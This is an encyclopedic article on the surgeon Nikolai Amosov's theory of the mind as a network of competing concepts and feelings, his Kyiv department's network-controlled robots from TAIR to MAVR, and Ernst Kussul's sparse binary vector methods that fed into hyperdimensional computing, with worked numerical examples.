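# Nikolai Amosov's Influence on Artificial Intelligence Research

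## Amosov's model of the mind and the Kyiv biocybernetics department

Nikolai Amosov (1913–2002), Mykola Amosov in Ukrainian, was a heart surgeon in Kyiv who for about thirty years also ran a department that tried to build computer models of the human mind. The department worked in biocybernetics, the study of living things, including the brain, as systems that process information and control themselves. His group simulated thinking in the 1960s and early 1970s and then built mobile robots. One of its members, Ernst Kussul, later devised ways of coding information in neural networks that are now part of hyperdimensional computing, which works with vectors of thousands of components. The work began with a theory Amosov published in 1965, which treats the mind as a network of concepts, feelings and actions that compete for attention.

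Amosov finished a college of mechanics in 1932, qualified as a doctor in Arkhangelsk in 1939 and completed a correspondence course at the Soviet Industrial Institute in 1940, according to the Encyclopedia of Ukraine's *Amosov, Nikolai* (1984). In 1955 he founded the first heart surgery clinic in Ukraine. He wrote more than 400 scholarly works, as well as memoirs and fiction, including a novel published in English as *The Open Heart*. The encyclopedia describes him as one of the founders of the Ukrainian school of biological, medical and psychological cybernetics. Ukraine's National Academy of Sciences awards a prize in his name for work in fields including heart surgery, biocybernetics and artificial intelligence, according to the academy's *Амосов Микола Михайлович*.

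### The department and its director

Accounts differ by a year on when the department began. A centenary tribute in the *Ukrainian Neurosurgical Journal*, *Академіку Миколі Михайловичу Амосову — 100 років* (2013), gives 1960, while other biographies have Amosov heading it from 1959. Both dates are earlier than the founding of the Institute of Cybernetics, to which the department belonged. The Academy of Sciences opened a Computing Center in Kyiv in 1957 and turned it into the institute in 1962, according to the Encyclopedia of Ukraine's *Institute of Cybernetics of the National Academy of Sciences of Ukraine*. The first director was the mathematician Viktor Glushkov, whose name the institute has carried since 1982, according to the Енциклопедія Сучасної України's *Кібернетики Інститут ім. В. Глушкова НАНУ* (2013).

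Glushkov's part in the department is easier to infer than to document. *Memoires of Victor Glushkov*, which he dictated in January 1982, in the last days of his life, describes a rule of "decentralized responsibility" under which he gave each area of research to a manager and interfered as little as he could, even when he thought the manager was doing everything wrong. This rule would have given a surgeon with an unusual theory a good deal of freedom. But Glushkov also held that an institute should take on long-term research only if it could divide the work into stages, each with some scientific and practical value of its own. A model of the whole mind fits that requirement less well. Nothing in either rule suggests that Glushkov shaped the theory. Most likely, he gave it an institutional home, with access to computers and to people who could program them.

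### Why the whole mind

Amosov formulated his hypothesis about the brain in 1964 and published it in Russian in 1965 as *Modeling of Thinking and the Mind*. An English edition followed in 1967. According to the department's own history, reposted on the cyberneticzoo page *1972-5 – TAIR Autonomous Robot*, Amosov wanted to simulate the brain of a human being as a member of society, rather than simulate memory, perception or learning separately.

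Amosov gave his reasons for building computer models in *Моделирование сложных систем* (*Modelling of Complex Systems*, 1968), a booklet for general readers. Writing as a doctor, he argued that people suffer from illness, bad upbringing and bad social relations because nobody knows how to control systems as complex as a body or a mind, and that control requires a model. Physiology and psychology had produced plenty of verbal models, but these do nothing until somebody reads them, and each reader interprets them differently, whereas a computer model runs without a reader. Specialists who each understand one part of a system could also write their parts as programs and join them, which previously only a genius could do, in his or her head.

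Amosov considered other ways to build such a model. He thought block diagrams, in which each block carries out a fixed procedure, were good enough for diagnosis or machine translation, where time plays no part, but unsuitable for a working model of a living system. Analogue electronics had a great advantage because all the elements act at once, as in a brain, but it was very hard to make circuits that learned. He preferred networks calculated step by step on a digital machine. He also thought people were wrong to call them neural networks. This fits his theory, in which an element need not be a nerve cell. It can be an organ, a person or an idea, and the modeller treats it as a black box with inputs and outputs.

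### How an M-network works

Amosov modelled the mind as a network, called the M-network, in which each node stands for a concept, feeling or action and has a level of excitation. In the booklet he calls the nodes "models" because each reflects something, such as an object in the world, a bodily need or a movement.

The nodes lie on levels that Amosov called floors, with the sense receptors at the bottom. In his simplest example, four receptors fire together and excite two nodes on the second floor. Those two excite one node on the third, which stands for the whole picture. The nodes recognise sequences in time in a similar way. A single receptor that switches on and off produces a stream of ones and zeros. Each second-floor node recognises one run of three digits, and a third-floor node recognises two particular runs in succession, such as 101 followed by 110. Amosov called the spatial patterns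 letters and the sequences words. He added that in a real brain the matching is only approximate. Many similar patterns excite the same higher node, which saves memory but makes it impossible to recover the exact picture from that node.

The model has two forms of memory. Short-term memory is the excitation of nodes, and a node holds its content for as long as it stays active. Long-term memory is stored in the links between nodes, which carry excitation more easily with use and fade with disuse. A node also becomes more active after it has been used.

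Amosov illustrated how the two forms combine using the example of an animal that sees a wolf, a sheep and a river. The animal has a node for each of them but none for the whole scene. As it looks from one to the next, temporary links join the three nodes in the order of looking and last long enough for it to choose a reaction. If the scene keeps recurring, the links strengthen and a new node for the whole scene forms at a higher level. After that, the sight of the wolf is enough to excite the nodes for the sheep, the river and the scene. Amosov took this to be the basis of foresight, since the animal can recognise the scene from its first part, as a reader recognises a word from its first letters, and act before the rest has happened.

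In Amosov's model, nodes for feelings determine what the system does. An image is usually linked to several possible actions, and whichever feeling is active makes one of them easier to start. Hunger comes from the body, while fear and anger come from nodes that represent the outside world. In people, upbringing adds feelings such as duty, which training can make strong enough to suppress the innate ones.

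In Amosov's model, a person facing a choice imagines taking each action and stores how pleasant and how unpleasant the expected result feels. The person also has models of other people, which Amosov labelled "not-I", and imagines the options from their side too. The model includes society in this way, because other people's expected feelings add to the person's own pleasure or displeasure. The person acts only after comparing all the results.

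A single scene excites nodes in the network for the whole, its parts and qualities such as loudness, all at once. To prevent a muddle, Amosov added the amplification–inhibition system, known by its Russian initials as SUT, which strengthens the most excited node and suppresses the rest. He identified this with attention and called it the first stage of consciousness. The suppressed nodes go on processing information weakly, and one of them can take over if it becomes important. Amosov explained the subconscious this way, as a form of information processing rather than a place in the brain. Kussul contributed to this part of the theory early on. *Building large-scale hierarchical models of the world with binary sparse distributed representations* (Rachkovskij and Kussul, 2000) lists a 1969 paper by Amosov and Kussul on a possible structure for the system.

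### Calculating the network

The booklet states the update rules in words and leaves the equations to the builder of each model. The builder first draws the nodes and links, then gives every node two "characteristics". The static one is an algebraic equation for the output that a node settles at when its inputs stay constant. The dynamic one is a differential equation for how the output moves when the inputs change. Solving all the differential equations together was out of the question for a large network, so Amosov recommended an approximation. Start from a stable state, cut time into short intervals, assume that nothing changes within an interval, and work out every node's output at its end. The intervals should be no longer than the delay with which a node responds, or the feedback between nodes will come out wrong. In modern notation each step has the form

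*x*(*t* + Δ*t*) = *F*(*x*(*t*), *u*(*t*)),

where *x* is the excitation of a node, *u* is everything that reaches it over its links, and *F* is the characteristic that the builder has chosen for it.

This example of how the model behaves uses a rule and numbers invented for illustration, not taken from Amosov's work. A person at a desk has three competing action nodes: "read", "eat" and "answer the phone". In each interval, a node keeps 80 percent of its excitation and adds whatever arrives over its links. The page on the desk adds 0.10 to "read". A hunger node with excitation 0.5 adds 0.20 to "eat" over a link of strength 0.4. The phone is silent, so "answer the phone" receives nothing. The amplification–inhibition system then multiplies the strongest node's excitation by 1.25 and halves that of the other two.

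| | Read | Eat | Phone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Interval 1, after inputs | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.24 |
| Interval 1, after amplification and inhibition | 0.29 | 0.75 | 0.12 |
| Interval 2, after inputs | 0.33 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Interval 2, after amplification and inhibition | 0.17 | 1.00 | 0.05 |

"Read" starts ahead, but hunger puts "eat" in front by 0.02, and two intervals later the gap is 0.83. Without the hunger node, "eat" would have stood at 0.40 after the first inputs and "read" would have won. If the phone now rings, the sound has to add almost a full unit of excitation to draw attention from food, because "eat" will stand at 1.00 after the next inputs and "phone" has only about 0.04 left to build on. Learning would change the link strengths. If each use added 0.01 to the link between hunger and "eat", the same hunger would excite "eat" slightly more each time.

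The example also shows how much depends on the builder's choices. With a factor of 1.05 instead of 1.25 and milder inhibition, the person would dither for longer. Amosov knew that physiology and psychology could not supply such numbers, since almost all their findings were qualitative. He therefore proposed "heuristic modelling", in which specialists guess the missing characteristics, run the model, compare its behaviour with that of the real system and adjust the guesses until the two agree. He fairly called the result a modern kind of hypothesis. A model tuned until it behaves like a person shows that the theory can produce such behaviour, but it is weak evidence that a brain produces it in the same way, because a different network with its own tuning might do equally well.

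### One node for one concept

M-networks use local representation, in which each node stands for one concept, such as "wolf" or "hunger". This makes a network easy to read and to build by hand. Rachkovskij and Kussul acknowledge both advantages and add that simulating toy tasks takes little computation, but they say problems arise when scaling up to a model of the real world. Kussul's later networks used distributed representation, in which a concept is a pattern over many nodes.

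Amosov recognized part of the difficulty in 1968. He wrote that higher floors could contain more nodes, and that no memory could hold a node for every possible picture of the world. His workaround, as in the story of the wolf, was to look at a complicated scene piece by piece and join the nodes for the familiar pieces with temporary links. This removes the need to store a node for each scene that occurs only once, but every recurring scene or idea still needs its own node and links to whatever it is associated with. A person accumulates a great many of these over several decades. Amosov also expected that a network of several thousand elements would take so long to recalculate at each interval that the results would lose their value.

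### The M-automata

In the early 1970s the department used M-networks to control simulated agents, which it called M-automata. Amosov published the book *Automata and Intelligent Behavior* in 1973 with A. M. Kasatkin, L. M. Kasatkina and S. A. Talaev. That year the same four wrote the paper *Intelligent Behaviour Systems Based on Semantic Networks* with Kussul and V. D. Fomenko. The paper presented the main "psychological programs" as semantic networks, whose nodes carry meanings, and proposed mechanisms for planning, making decisions, forming complex concepts and evaluating situations.

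That list is narrower than the theory of 1965. All four abilities belong to a single agent with a task to complete, and the list omits the imagined feelings of other people, which made Amosov's subject a social being. This follows a distinction he had drawn in the booklet between a full "model of the personality", with creativity and will, and an "artificial intellect" that would reproduce only the part of thinking concerned with meaning. He proposed to begin with the artificial intellect, which he expected to be useful fairly directly, by taking over some of the work of digesting scientific literature that was growing every year "like an avalanche".

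The abstract of the 1973 paper mentions experimental studies but gives no scores or success rates, so it shows what the group tried to simulate but not how well the automata performed. The theory remained part of Amosov's thinking, and Amosov (1979) still cited the 1965 book and the automata book together in *Algorithm of intellect and its evolution*. By then his colleagues had also moved their networks from the computer into robots.

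### How Soviet scientists received the book

If the department's history is right about the mood of the time, Amosov published at a good moment. It describes the reaction of Soviet scientific circles as "weakly aggressive". Physiologists had just had a long dispute in the journal *Voprosy filosofii* over Ivan Pavlov's theory of higher nervous activity, which had dominated Soviet brain science. Pavlov's defenders had fared badly, and it had become easier to say that the higher functions of the brain do not reduce to the lower ones. Psychologists had begun to treat mental processes as information processing, although the official doctrines in their field were still influential.

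The book met hostility but no official rejection, and the department carried on without interference. According to the history, this could not have happened five or ten years earlier, and it was possible partly because Amosov had a seat in the Supreme Soviet, the country's legislature. His seat was an important argument that his theories were ideologically acceptable.

This is the department's own recollection, from long after the events. It names no critic of the book, quotes no review, and says only that the seat "apparently" played a role. The claim is plausible, since a famous surgeon and deputy would have been an awkward target, but the changes in physiology and psychology that the same account describes might have protected the book on their own. The history also says that the book served as a "bible" for several generations of researchers in the department and beyond it. Later publications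 partly support this for the Kyiv researchers, since Kussul was still citing the English edition in 2000, in a paper that argued for a different kind of network.

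## Robots controlled by neural networks, 1972–1991

In 1968 Amosov preferred to calculate his networks on a digital machine, because he thought it very hard to make circuits that learn. Four years later his colleague Ernst Kussul began to build a hardware neural network, using physical circuits of transistors and resistors instead of a program, and put it on a cart. According to the department's history, *1972-5*, Amosov strongly objected to this digression into hardware until his colleagues reassured him. The history does not give his reasons, but the 1968 booklet suggests that one may have been the difficulty of making circuits that learn.

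The department wanted practical results, and mobile robots suited a group whose theory described a whole agent. Building the networks in hardware also avoided the slow recalculation that Amosov expected if large networks ran on a digital computer.

### Who deserves the credit

Kussul received his doctorate in neural networks from the Institute of Cybernetics in 1967. He started and supervised the robot work, and became head of the department when Amosov left the post. Popular accounts tend to credit Amosov instead. An undated Ukrainian teaching text, *Розвиток робототехніки в Україні* (*The Development of Robotics in Ukraine*), describes the institute building its first autonomous robot under Amosov's leadership and does not mention Kussul.

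The group listed authors in Russian alphabetical order on the conference paper about that robot, as on its other papers of the period, so Amosov's name coming first is not evidence that he led the work. The department's history may be biased toward Kussul, who later ran the department, but its writers plainly admired Amosov and are unlikely to have invented an argument that he lost. It is fairest to credit Amosov with the theory and the department, and Kussul and his team with the robots.

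### How TAIR chose its way

The team developed the first robot, TAIR (Transport Automatic Integral Robot), between 1972 and 1975. It was a powered three-wheeled cart with a rangefinder to measure the distance to objects and touch sensors to register contact. The team gave the robot the coordinates of a point, and it had to get there without running into anything. Amosov, Kussul and Fomenko (1975) described the network's general structure and input data in *Transport Robot with Network Control System*.

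Each node was a transistor circuit and each link was a resistor. The current through a resistor equals the voltage across it divided by its resistance, so a low resistance makes a strong link and a high resistance makes a weak one. Where several links meet at a node, their currents add up. If the sending nodes have voltages *V*₁, *V*₂ and so on, and the resistors have resistances *R*₁, *R*₂ and so on, the node receives roughly

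*I* = *V*₁/*R*₁ + *V*₂/*R*₂ + …

A transistor can also reverse the sign of an input, so that it counts against the node instead of for it.

The following example traces a decision through a small circuit of this kind, using illustrative wiring and numbers, not TAIR's own. Of three action nodes, "left", "straight" and "right", the one with the most current controls the motors. The selection works much like that of the amplification–inhibition system in Amosov's theory.

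The destination is straight ahead, but a tree is in the way and a bench is to the left. The node for "destination ahead" is at 5 volts. It sends 0.50 milliamps to "straight" through a 10-kilohm resistor, and 0.20 milliamps to each of "left" and "right" through 25 kilohms. The rangefinder has put "obstacle ahead" at 6 volts, which takes 0.40 milliamps away from "straight" through 15 kilohms. The bench is farther away than the tree, so "obstacle left" is only at 3 volts and takes 0.15 milliamps away from "left" through 20 kilohms. This leaves "right" with the most current, so the cart turns right.

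After the turn, both the tree and the destination are on the left. A node for "destination left" sends 0.50 to "left" and 0.20 to "straight". The tree is now so close that "obstacle left" rises to 8 volts and subtracts 0.40 from "left", so the cart drives straight on. Once the cart has passed the tree, "obstacle left" no longer subtracts that 0.40, and the cart turns left towards its destination.

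| Situation | Left (mA) | Straight (mA) | Right (mA) | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree ahead, bench to the left | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 | Turns right |
| Tree and destination to the left | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.00 | Drives straight |
| Tree behind, destination to the left | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.00 | Turns left |

The cart gets round the tree by reacting three times to what is near it, with no map or plan stored in the circuit. But the result depends heavily on the resistors. With 25 kilohms instead of 15 on the link from "obstacle ahead", detecting the tree would subtract only 0.24 from "straight", leaving 0.26. That is more than either turn has, so the cart would drive into the tree. Somebody would then have to find the wrong resistor and replace it.

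Gol'tsev and Kussul' (1982), in *Description of a moving robot as a neuron-like network*, described a robot whose navigation system continuously updated its coordinates, while an operator set the coordinates of the destination. Subtracting the robot's coordinates from the destination's gives the direction to the destination.

### The trials in the park

The team tested TAIR in the park by Amosov's heart surgery clinic, where the department had its rooms at the time. According to the history, the robot moved purposefully through the park and avoided the obstacles it met there, including people, trees and benches. In September 1975 the team presented its results and showed a short film about the robot at the Fourth International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence in Tbilisi.

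It is hard to tell from this how well TAIR drove. The history gives no speed, distance, number of runs or count of collisions. The abstract of the 1975 paper describes the network and plans for further work but gives no results. A film can show a robot getting round a bench, but not how often it failed to do so. People are also easy obstacles to avoid, because most of them will step aside for a motorised cart. Gol'tsev and Kussul' did report experimental results in 1982, but these came from a laboratory mock-up and don't measure TAIR's performance outdoors.

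The team concluded that a hardware neural network could in principle control an entirely autonomous robot, a claim that a few successful runs would be enough to support. They also learned from the trials how complicated it was to organise a robot's interaction with a natural environment, and that the network would have to be trainable.

The links in Amosov's theory change with use, but an ordinary resistor keeps the same resistance however often the robot runs. The builders therefore have to choose the strength of every link in advance, for every combination of obstacles the robot might meet. This may be manageable in a laboratory, but a park has too many combinations.

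### A second kind of network at Tbilisi

*Active Semantic Networks in Robots with Independent Control* (Amosov, Kasatkin and Kasatkina, 1975), printed just before the TAIR paper in the conference proceedings, returned to the semantic networks that Amosov and colleagues had written about as a single team in 1973. By 1975 Amosov was working in two teams, with Kussul and Fomenko on the cart and with Kasatkin and Kasatkina on the semantic networks.

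In a semantic network, one node might stand for "bench" and another for "obstacle", with a link recording that a bench is an obstacle. Usually the network only stores facts, and a separate program searches it. "Active" in the title probably means that the nodes excite one another, as in an M-network, so that the network does the searching itself.

TAIR's network dealt with distances, contacts and directions, so the robot would treat a tree and a person two metres away as the same thing. A robot with a semantic network could in principle tell them apart, recall that people move, and wait for the person but drive round the tree. Perception would be much harder for this robot, because it would have to identify an object before it could use any of its knowledge. The Kasatkins' other work from the 1970s took a similar direction. Kasatkin wrote about how to represent relations in a robot's knowledge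 and about a robot's model of itself, and Kasatkina wrote about how to compress the description of a scene.

The two approaches look complementary, with one suited to quick reactions and the other to planning. The history of the department's robots mentions no machine that combined them or was controlled by a semantic network.

### The contrast with Shakey

Shakey, the best-known mobile robot of the time, relied on planning. Researchers at SRI in California worked on it from 1966 to 1972, and Nilsson (1984) collected their technical reports in *Shakey the Robot*. Like TAIR, Shakey was a wheeled vehicle with a rangefinder and touch sensors, but it also had a television camera, and a large computer elsewhere controlled it by radio. A program called STRIPS used the computer's model of Shakey's world to plan a sequence of actions such as "go to" and "push", and another program carried out and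 monitored the sequence. At the start of the project, the SRI group had explicitly ruled out controlling a vehicle with a few simple onboard circuits, an approach much closer to what Kussul built.

Shakey could plan routes and rearrange simple objects, and there is no sign that TAIR could do either. But Shakey could move only on nearly flat surfaces, and its first visual system depended on even lighting, an unmarked floor, and blocks that the researchers had painted red, grey or white. TAIR carried its controller on board and drove outdoors among people who were not part of the experiment. Without performance figures for TAIR, it makes little sense to say which robot was better.

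### Was TAIR the first?

The department's history describes TAIR as the first autonomous transport robot in the USSR. This claim depends heavily on the words "autonomous" and "transport". The Soviet rover Lunokhod 1, a mobile robot, was driving on the Moon in November 1970, before work on TAIR began, but it was not autonomous because a crew on Earth steered it.

The *Proceedings of the Fourth International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence*, held in Tbilisi in 1975, list several Soviet papers on mobile robots besides the one on TAIR. Beletskii and two co-authors wrote on the dynamics of two-legged walking, Kugushev and Jaroshevskij on how a robot should select its gait, and Okhotsimsky and Platonov on a perceptive robot moving in a three-dimensional world. Yakubovich and colleagues wrote on the hierarchical control of an "integral robot", a term also used in TAIR's full name.

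Two more of these projects were mainly about methods of control. Narin'yani (1975), in *Walking Robot*, tested a control model with as little fixed order as possible. The model came almost unchanged from the theory of asynchronous programming, in which parts of a program run without a set sequence, and walking was a convenient test problem. Kuzin (1975), in *Planning the Activity of Robot with Artificial Intelligence*, treated a robot's surroundings as a body of interrelated data and planning as a procedure that works on the data, an approach closer to Shakey's than to TAIR's.

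None of these papers appears to describe a wheeled vehicle that found its own way to a destination. A Moscow institute of agricultural engineering did build a robot named Mobile Autonomous Robot, but only in the early 1980s. So the claim is plausible, and TAIR may well have been the first such robot that Soviet researchers showed in public. It is harder to rule out an earlier one, because a conference programme would not include a machine that a factory or a military institute kept to itself, and the claim comes from the people who built TAIR. The teaching text slightly overstates the claim by dating the finished robot to 1972, when work on it started. "Transport" may also be an overstatement, because the history does not mention TAIR carrying a load.

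### MALYSH, STAR and MAVR

In 1979 the team returned to the problem of training. They used a prototype called MALYSH (Russian for "little one") to study whether a robot with a neural network could be taught. The history does not explain how MALYSH learned or how much, although this was the main question the park trials had left open.

STAR followed in 1980–1981. The team used this prototype to develop control algorithms for a "large" transport robot based on a commercial truck loader. Gol'tsev and Kussul' submitted their paper in January 1981, so their mock-up dates from the same years as MALYSH and STAR, although their abstract does not give the mock-up's name.

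The last robot, MAVR (1984–1986), was a project for the Soviet Ministry of Defence, which wanted an autonomous robot that could cross complex, uneven ground. The designers put the control circuits inside MAVR's barrel-shaped wheels for protection. Rangefinders, optical sensors and touch sensors fed an onboard neural network. A decision-making block then chose a direction or some other action, and the motors and other mechanisms carried it out.

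This is the same basic chain as in TAIR, with richer sensing and a sturdier build. The history describes MAVR's network both as hardware and as an onboard computer, so it may not have been a set of fixed resistors like TAIR's. The history praises MAVR's manoeuvrability but, as with TAIR, gives no measurements to support this. It also does not mention the ministry putting the robot into service.

### VESTA and the end of the robot work

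In the 1980s the department also applied neural networks to expert systems, programs that give specialised advice using knowledge collected from human experts. Much of this knowledge is hard to state as exact rules because it consists of vague judgements. For example, a surgeon may be certain that a weak heart counts strongly against an operation and that age counts slightly against it. A network can represent these judgements as a strong link and a weak one.

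The department's program VESTA helped experts set down their knowledge in this form, then automatically turned the resulting network into a decision-support system. VESTA is closer to Amosov's original programme than the robots are, because it relied on the judgement of specialists, as his heuristic modelling did. The history names no users of VESTA and gives no figures for the quality of its advice.

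In 1991 the group published its main results from the decade in a collective monograph, *Neurocomputers and Intelligent Robots*. The book covered MAVR and the work on expert systems, and went well beyond robotics. By then the department had built its last robot, MAVR.

Robotics became popular in the USSR in the 1980s, when the party and the government gave direct instructions to pursue it, and this gave many artificial intelligence researchers a niche. According to the history, the boom slowly faded because Soviet industry could not make effective use of the highly intelligent devices that scientists offered. This is the scientists' account, and without performance figures it is unclear whether the devices were ready for industry.

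According to the teaching text, a weak source, the institute's designs accounted for more than 100 industrial robots between 1975 and 1980, and 40 models were in serial production. If that is roughly right, Soviet factories could use robots that repeated a programmed task but had no place for autonomous ones. Work on MAVR finished in 1986, five years before the Soviet Union broke up, so the country's collapse does not explain the end of the department's robots.

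## From Kussul's networks to hyperdimensional computing

The trials in the park had shown Kussul's team that a robot's network would have to learn. During the 1980s the team also replaced the M-network's one node per concept with distributed representations.

The change began during the years of work on robots. A. D. Goltsev, who co-wrote a description of a robot with Kussul in 1982, had written a thesis in 1976 on how assemblies form in neural networks. An assembly is a group of neurons that tend to fire together, an idea the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed in 1949. By 1987 Kussul and T. V. Fedoseyeva were writing about using assemblies to recognise sounds. Rachkovskij and Kussul cited both Goltsev's thesis and the 1987 work in their 2000 paper on models of the world.

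### The trouble with one node per concept

Amosov had recognised that no memory could hold a node for every possible scene. Kleyko, Rachkovskij and colleagues add in *A Survey on Hyperdimensional Computing aka Vector Symbolic Architectures, Part I* (2021) that separate nodes do not show whether two things are alike. "Spaniel" and "poodle" are different nodes, and a program has to follow their links to find that both are dogs.

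Patterns help with both problems. With two active nodes per concept, 100 nodes can represent 4,950 concepts if concepts may share nodes, but only 50 if they may not. If spaniels and poodles have similar patterns, comparing the patterns is enough to show that they are alike.

But patterns have a serious problem of their own, known as the superposition catastrophe. Suppose a network represents a red circle and a blue square by activating the patterns for "red", "circle", "blue" and "square" together. A red square and a blue circle would activate exactly the same nodes. The active nodes therefore indicate which colors and shapes are present, but not which color belongs to which shape. An M-network solves this by giving the red circle its own node, but Kussul wanted to avoid the extra nodes this requires.

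### Associative-projective neural networks

Kussul, Rachkovskij and T. N. Baidyk presented their answer, associative-projective neural networks, at a conference in Nîmes in 1991. These networks represent everything, from a simple feature to a complicated scene, as a binary vector of the same length with few ones, typically one percent of the elements. Two unrelated vectors of length 100,000 with 1,000 ones each share about 10 ones by chance, so an overlap of several hundred reliably indicates that two vectors are related.

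The architecture consists of modules, each of which handles one kind of information, such as vision, touch or planning, at one level of complexity (Kleyko, Rachkovskij and colleagues, *A Survey on Hyperdimensional Computing aka Vector Symbolic Architectures, Part II*, 2021). A module builds its vectors from those of lower levels or other kinds of module, as letters make up words and words make up sentences.

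Each module also has an associative memory, which can restore a damaged vector. A simple binary version of such a memory stores a vector by linking every pair of positions at which the vector has ones. Suppose, for illustration, that the memory holds 1,000 random vectors of the kind just described and receives a copy of one of them with 600 correct ones and 400 wrong ones. For each position, the memory counts the links to the ones in the copy. Positions where the original has ones get a count of about 640, because they are linked to all the correct ones and a few of the wrong ones. Other positions get about 95 on average. Keeping the 1,000 positions with the highest counts restores the original.

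The same memory is supposed to form general concepts. If it stores similar vectors for many dogs, for example, the vector components that often occur together acquire strong links and become a core that represents a typical dog. The rest form a fringe of details that distinguish one dog from another. Kleyko and colleagues call the modelling of this process fragmentary. They also list basic questions that nobody has answered exactly, such as how the network should pick out an object and its parts, decide which level an object belongs to, or recognise an object after it has turned or moved.

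A good deal of Amosov's programme survived in this design. The aim was still to model the whole world for an agent that acts in it, including events, feelings and the agent itself. The levels resemble Amosov's floors. The agent also stores triples of a situation, an action and the resulting situation, together with evaluations and costs, which resembles Amosov's account of choosing by imagined results. But the design no longer had a node that a builder could label "hunger", so the network was no longer easy to read. Kleyko and colleagues also mention no counterpart to the amplification–inhibition system, Amosov's mechanism of attention.

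### The thinning procedure

To overcome the superposition catastrophe, the group needed a way to combine vectors while recording which parts belonged together. They were already using one in 1990, which they called "normalization". *Binding and Normalization of Binary Sparse Distributed Representations by Context-Dependent Thinning* (Rachkovskij and Kussul, 2001) gives the full treatment.

The procedure starts with the union of the input vectors, which has a one wherever at least one input has a one:

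*z* = *a*₁ ∨ *a*₂ ∨ … ∨ *a*ₘ

It then shuffles the positions of *z* in *K* different ways. The shuffles, or permutations, are random, but the builder chooses them once and always uses the same ones. The result keeps a one of *z* only if at least one of the shuffled copies also has a one at that position:

⟨*z*⟩ = *z* ∧ (*ρ*₁(*z*) ∨ *ρ*₂(*z*) ∨ … ∨ *ρ*ₖ(*z*))

Here ∨ means "or", ∧ means "and", and each *ρ* is one permutation, up to the *K*th.

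A paper from the Technion in Haifa, *Efficient Context-Preserving Encoding and Decoding of Compositional Structures Using Sparse Binary Representations* (2025), gives a toy example with ten positions. One vector has ones at positions 1 and 2, and the other has ones at 7 and 8. Their union therefore has ones at 1, 2, 7 and 8. The example uses a single permutation, which shifts every position one place to the right and gives 2, 3, 8 and 9. Positions 2 and 8 are in both the union and its shifted copy, so they are kept, one from each input vector.

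A realistic example has five independent vectors of length 100,000, each with 1,000 ones. A position in their union is zero only if it is zero in all five, which has probability 0.99⁵, or about 0.951, so the union has about 4,900 ones. Each shuffled copy has a one at about 4.9 percent of positions, so with K permutations each one in *z* is kept with probability 1 − 0.951ᴷ. A single permutation would leave only about 240 ones, and four would leave about 890. Five leave 22.2 percent, or about 1,090, which is close to the 1,000 in each original vector. The result can therefore serve as a part of something larger, and the group can repeat the procedure at each level without the vectors filling up with ones.

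Roughly 222 of the survivors come from each of the five parts, so the whole still resembles its parts. The table gives the expected overlaps between the thinned vector for *a*, *b*, *c*, *d* and *e* and other vectors.

| Compared with | Ones in common |
|---|---|
| One of its parts, such as *a* | 222 |
| An unrelated vector with 1,000 ones | 11 |
| The thinned vector for *a*, *b*, *c*, *d* and a new part | 727 |
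| The thinned vector for *a* and four new parts | 93 |
| The thinned vector for five new parts | 12 |

The set of 222 ones that survive from *a* depends on the other four parts, because they supply most of the ones in the shuffled copies. If one of those four parts changes, about 184 of the same 222 ones survive. If all four change, only about 81 do. The surviving ones therefore record which parts *a* occurred with.

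The same effect separates the two scenes with coloured shapes, which would have identical vectors without thinning. A pair of vectors needs 35 permutations to be thinned to about 1,000 ones, because the union of two has fewer ones than the union of five. If the network thins "red" with "circle" and "blue" with "square", then joins the results, the scene shares only about 70 percent of its ones with the scene in which the colours are swapped.

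The number of permutations is a compromise, because using very few records the grouping more sharply but leaves hardly any of the 1s in *z*. If there are very many, nearly all the 1s survive, and the result is again a plain union with no record of grouping.

Thinning also loses the order of the parts, so "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" would come out the same. Shuffling each part according to its position before combining them solves this. Kleyko and colleagues credit Kussul and Baidyk with first proposing a version of this in 1993, when they shifted vectors to mark positions in images and sequences. Such shifts are now common throughout the field.

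In most other methods, the whole does not resemble its parts, so a program has to apply an inverse operation to recover them. After thinning, a program can find the parts by comparing the whole with every vector in its memory and picking out those with a large overlap. But according to the Technion paper, thinning has no direct inverse, takes more steps than the other methods, and could produce false matches when the memory holds many similar wholes.

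### From textures to analogies

The group tried its networks on practical recognition tasks. Rachkovskij and Kussul cite work on image textures (1991), sounds (1990 and 1991), word roots (1992), handwriting in drawings (1995) and continuous handwritten words (1999). Rachkovskij and Fedoseyeva used a neurocomputer that combined hardware and software for the sounds. Later the group moved to text. Misuno reported in a thesis, *Vector representation of information for retrieval and classification tasks*, that distributed vectors reduced the computation needed for classification without making the results worse. The thesis includes a program called Software Neurocomputer.

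Analogies were a harder test, because they depend on structure. To find the analogy between the solar system and an atom, a program has to match the sun with the nucleus and the planets with the electrons, although they look nothing alike. According to Kleyko and colleagues, matching by the overlap of sparse binary vectors at first worked only in the most straightforward cases. A later procedure gave each element a vector that combined its meaning with its role in the structure, and then matched the elements by similarity. It found the correct matches for the solar system and the atom, for the flow of water and the flow of heat, and for a complex example about schools. But three successes on standard examples from earlier research are little evidence of how well the procedure would handle analogies that nobody had prepared for it.

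Sparse binary vectors have also been compared with data on human readers. Psychologists have measured how seeing one string of letters changes the time a reader needs for another, and researchers have summarised the findings as 20 patterns of similarity between strings. The vectors, with permutations marking each letter's position, matched all 20 patterns, but only with certain similarity measures and settings. A rival method that uses complex numbers also matched them all. As with Amosov's heuristic modelling, a fit after tuning is only weak evidence for the model.

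### Kussul's group after the robots

Amosov left the department in 1988 to become an adviser to the institute's directorate, according to the biography *Амосов Микола Михайлович*. The new networks therefore matured under his successor, Kussul. Kussul published a book on associative neuron-like structures in 1992 and worked with Baidyk on encoding and shape recognition. By 2013 Kussul was writing about micromechanics and artificial intelligence in manufacturing.

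Rachkovskij worked on the vectors longest. He wrote his first dissertation in 1990 on multilevel assembly networks and his second, *Methods of neural distributed representation of information* (2008), on using sparse binary vectors to solve problems from precedents and analogies. By the time of the surveys, he worked at the International Research and Training Center for Information Technologies and Systems in Kyiv. A Swedish research foundation partly funded the surveys.

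Others from the robot years stayed in the field. Goltsev published a network for dividing images into textures in 1996. A. M. Kasatkin and L. M. Kasatkina, who had worked with Amosov on semantic networks, described a neural expert system in 1991, and Kasatkina later worked with Kussul on handwriting. S. A. Talaev may have stayed the longest. Someone of that name co-wrote the book on automata with Amosov in 1973, and *Neural distributed representation for intelligent information technologies and modeling of thinking* (Gritsenko, Rachkovskij and colleagues, 2013) lists the same name among its nine authors.

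### The method's place in the field today

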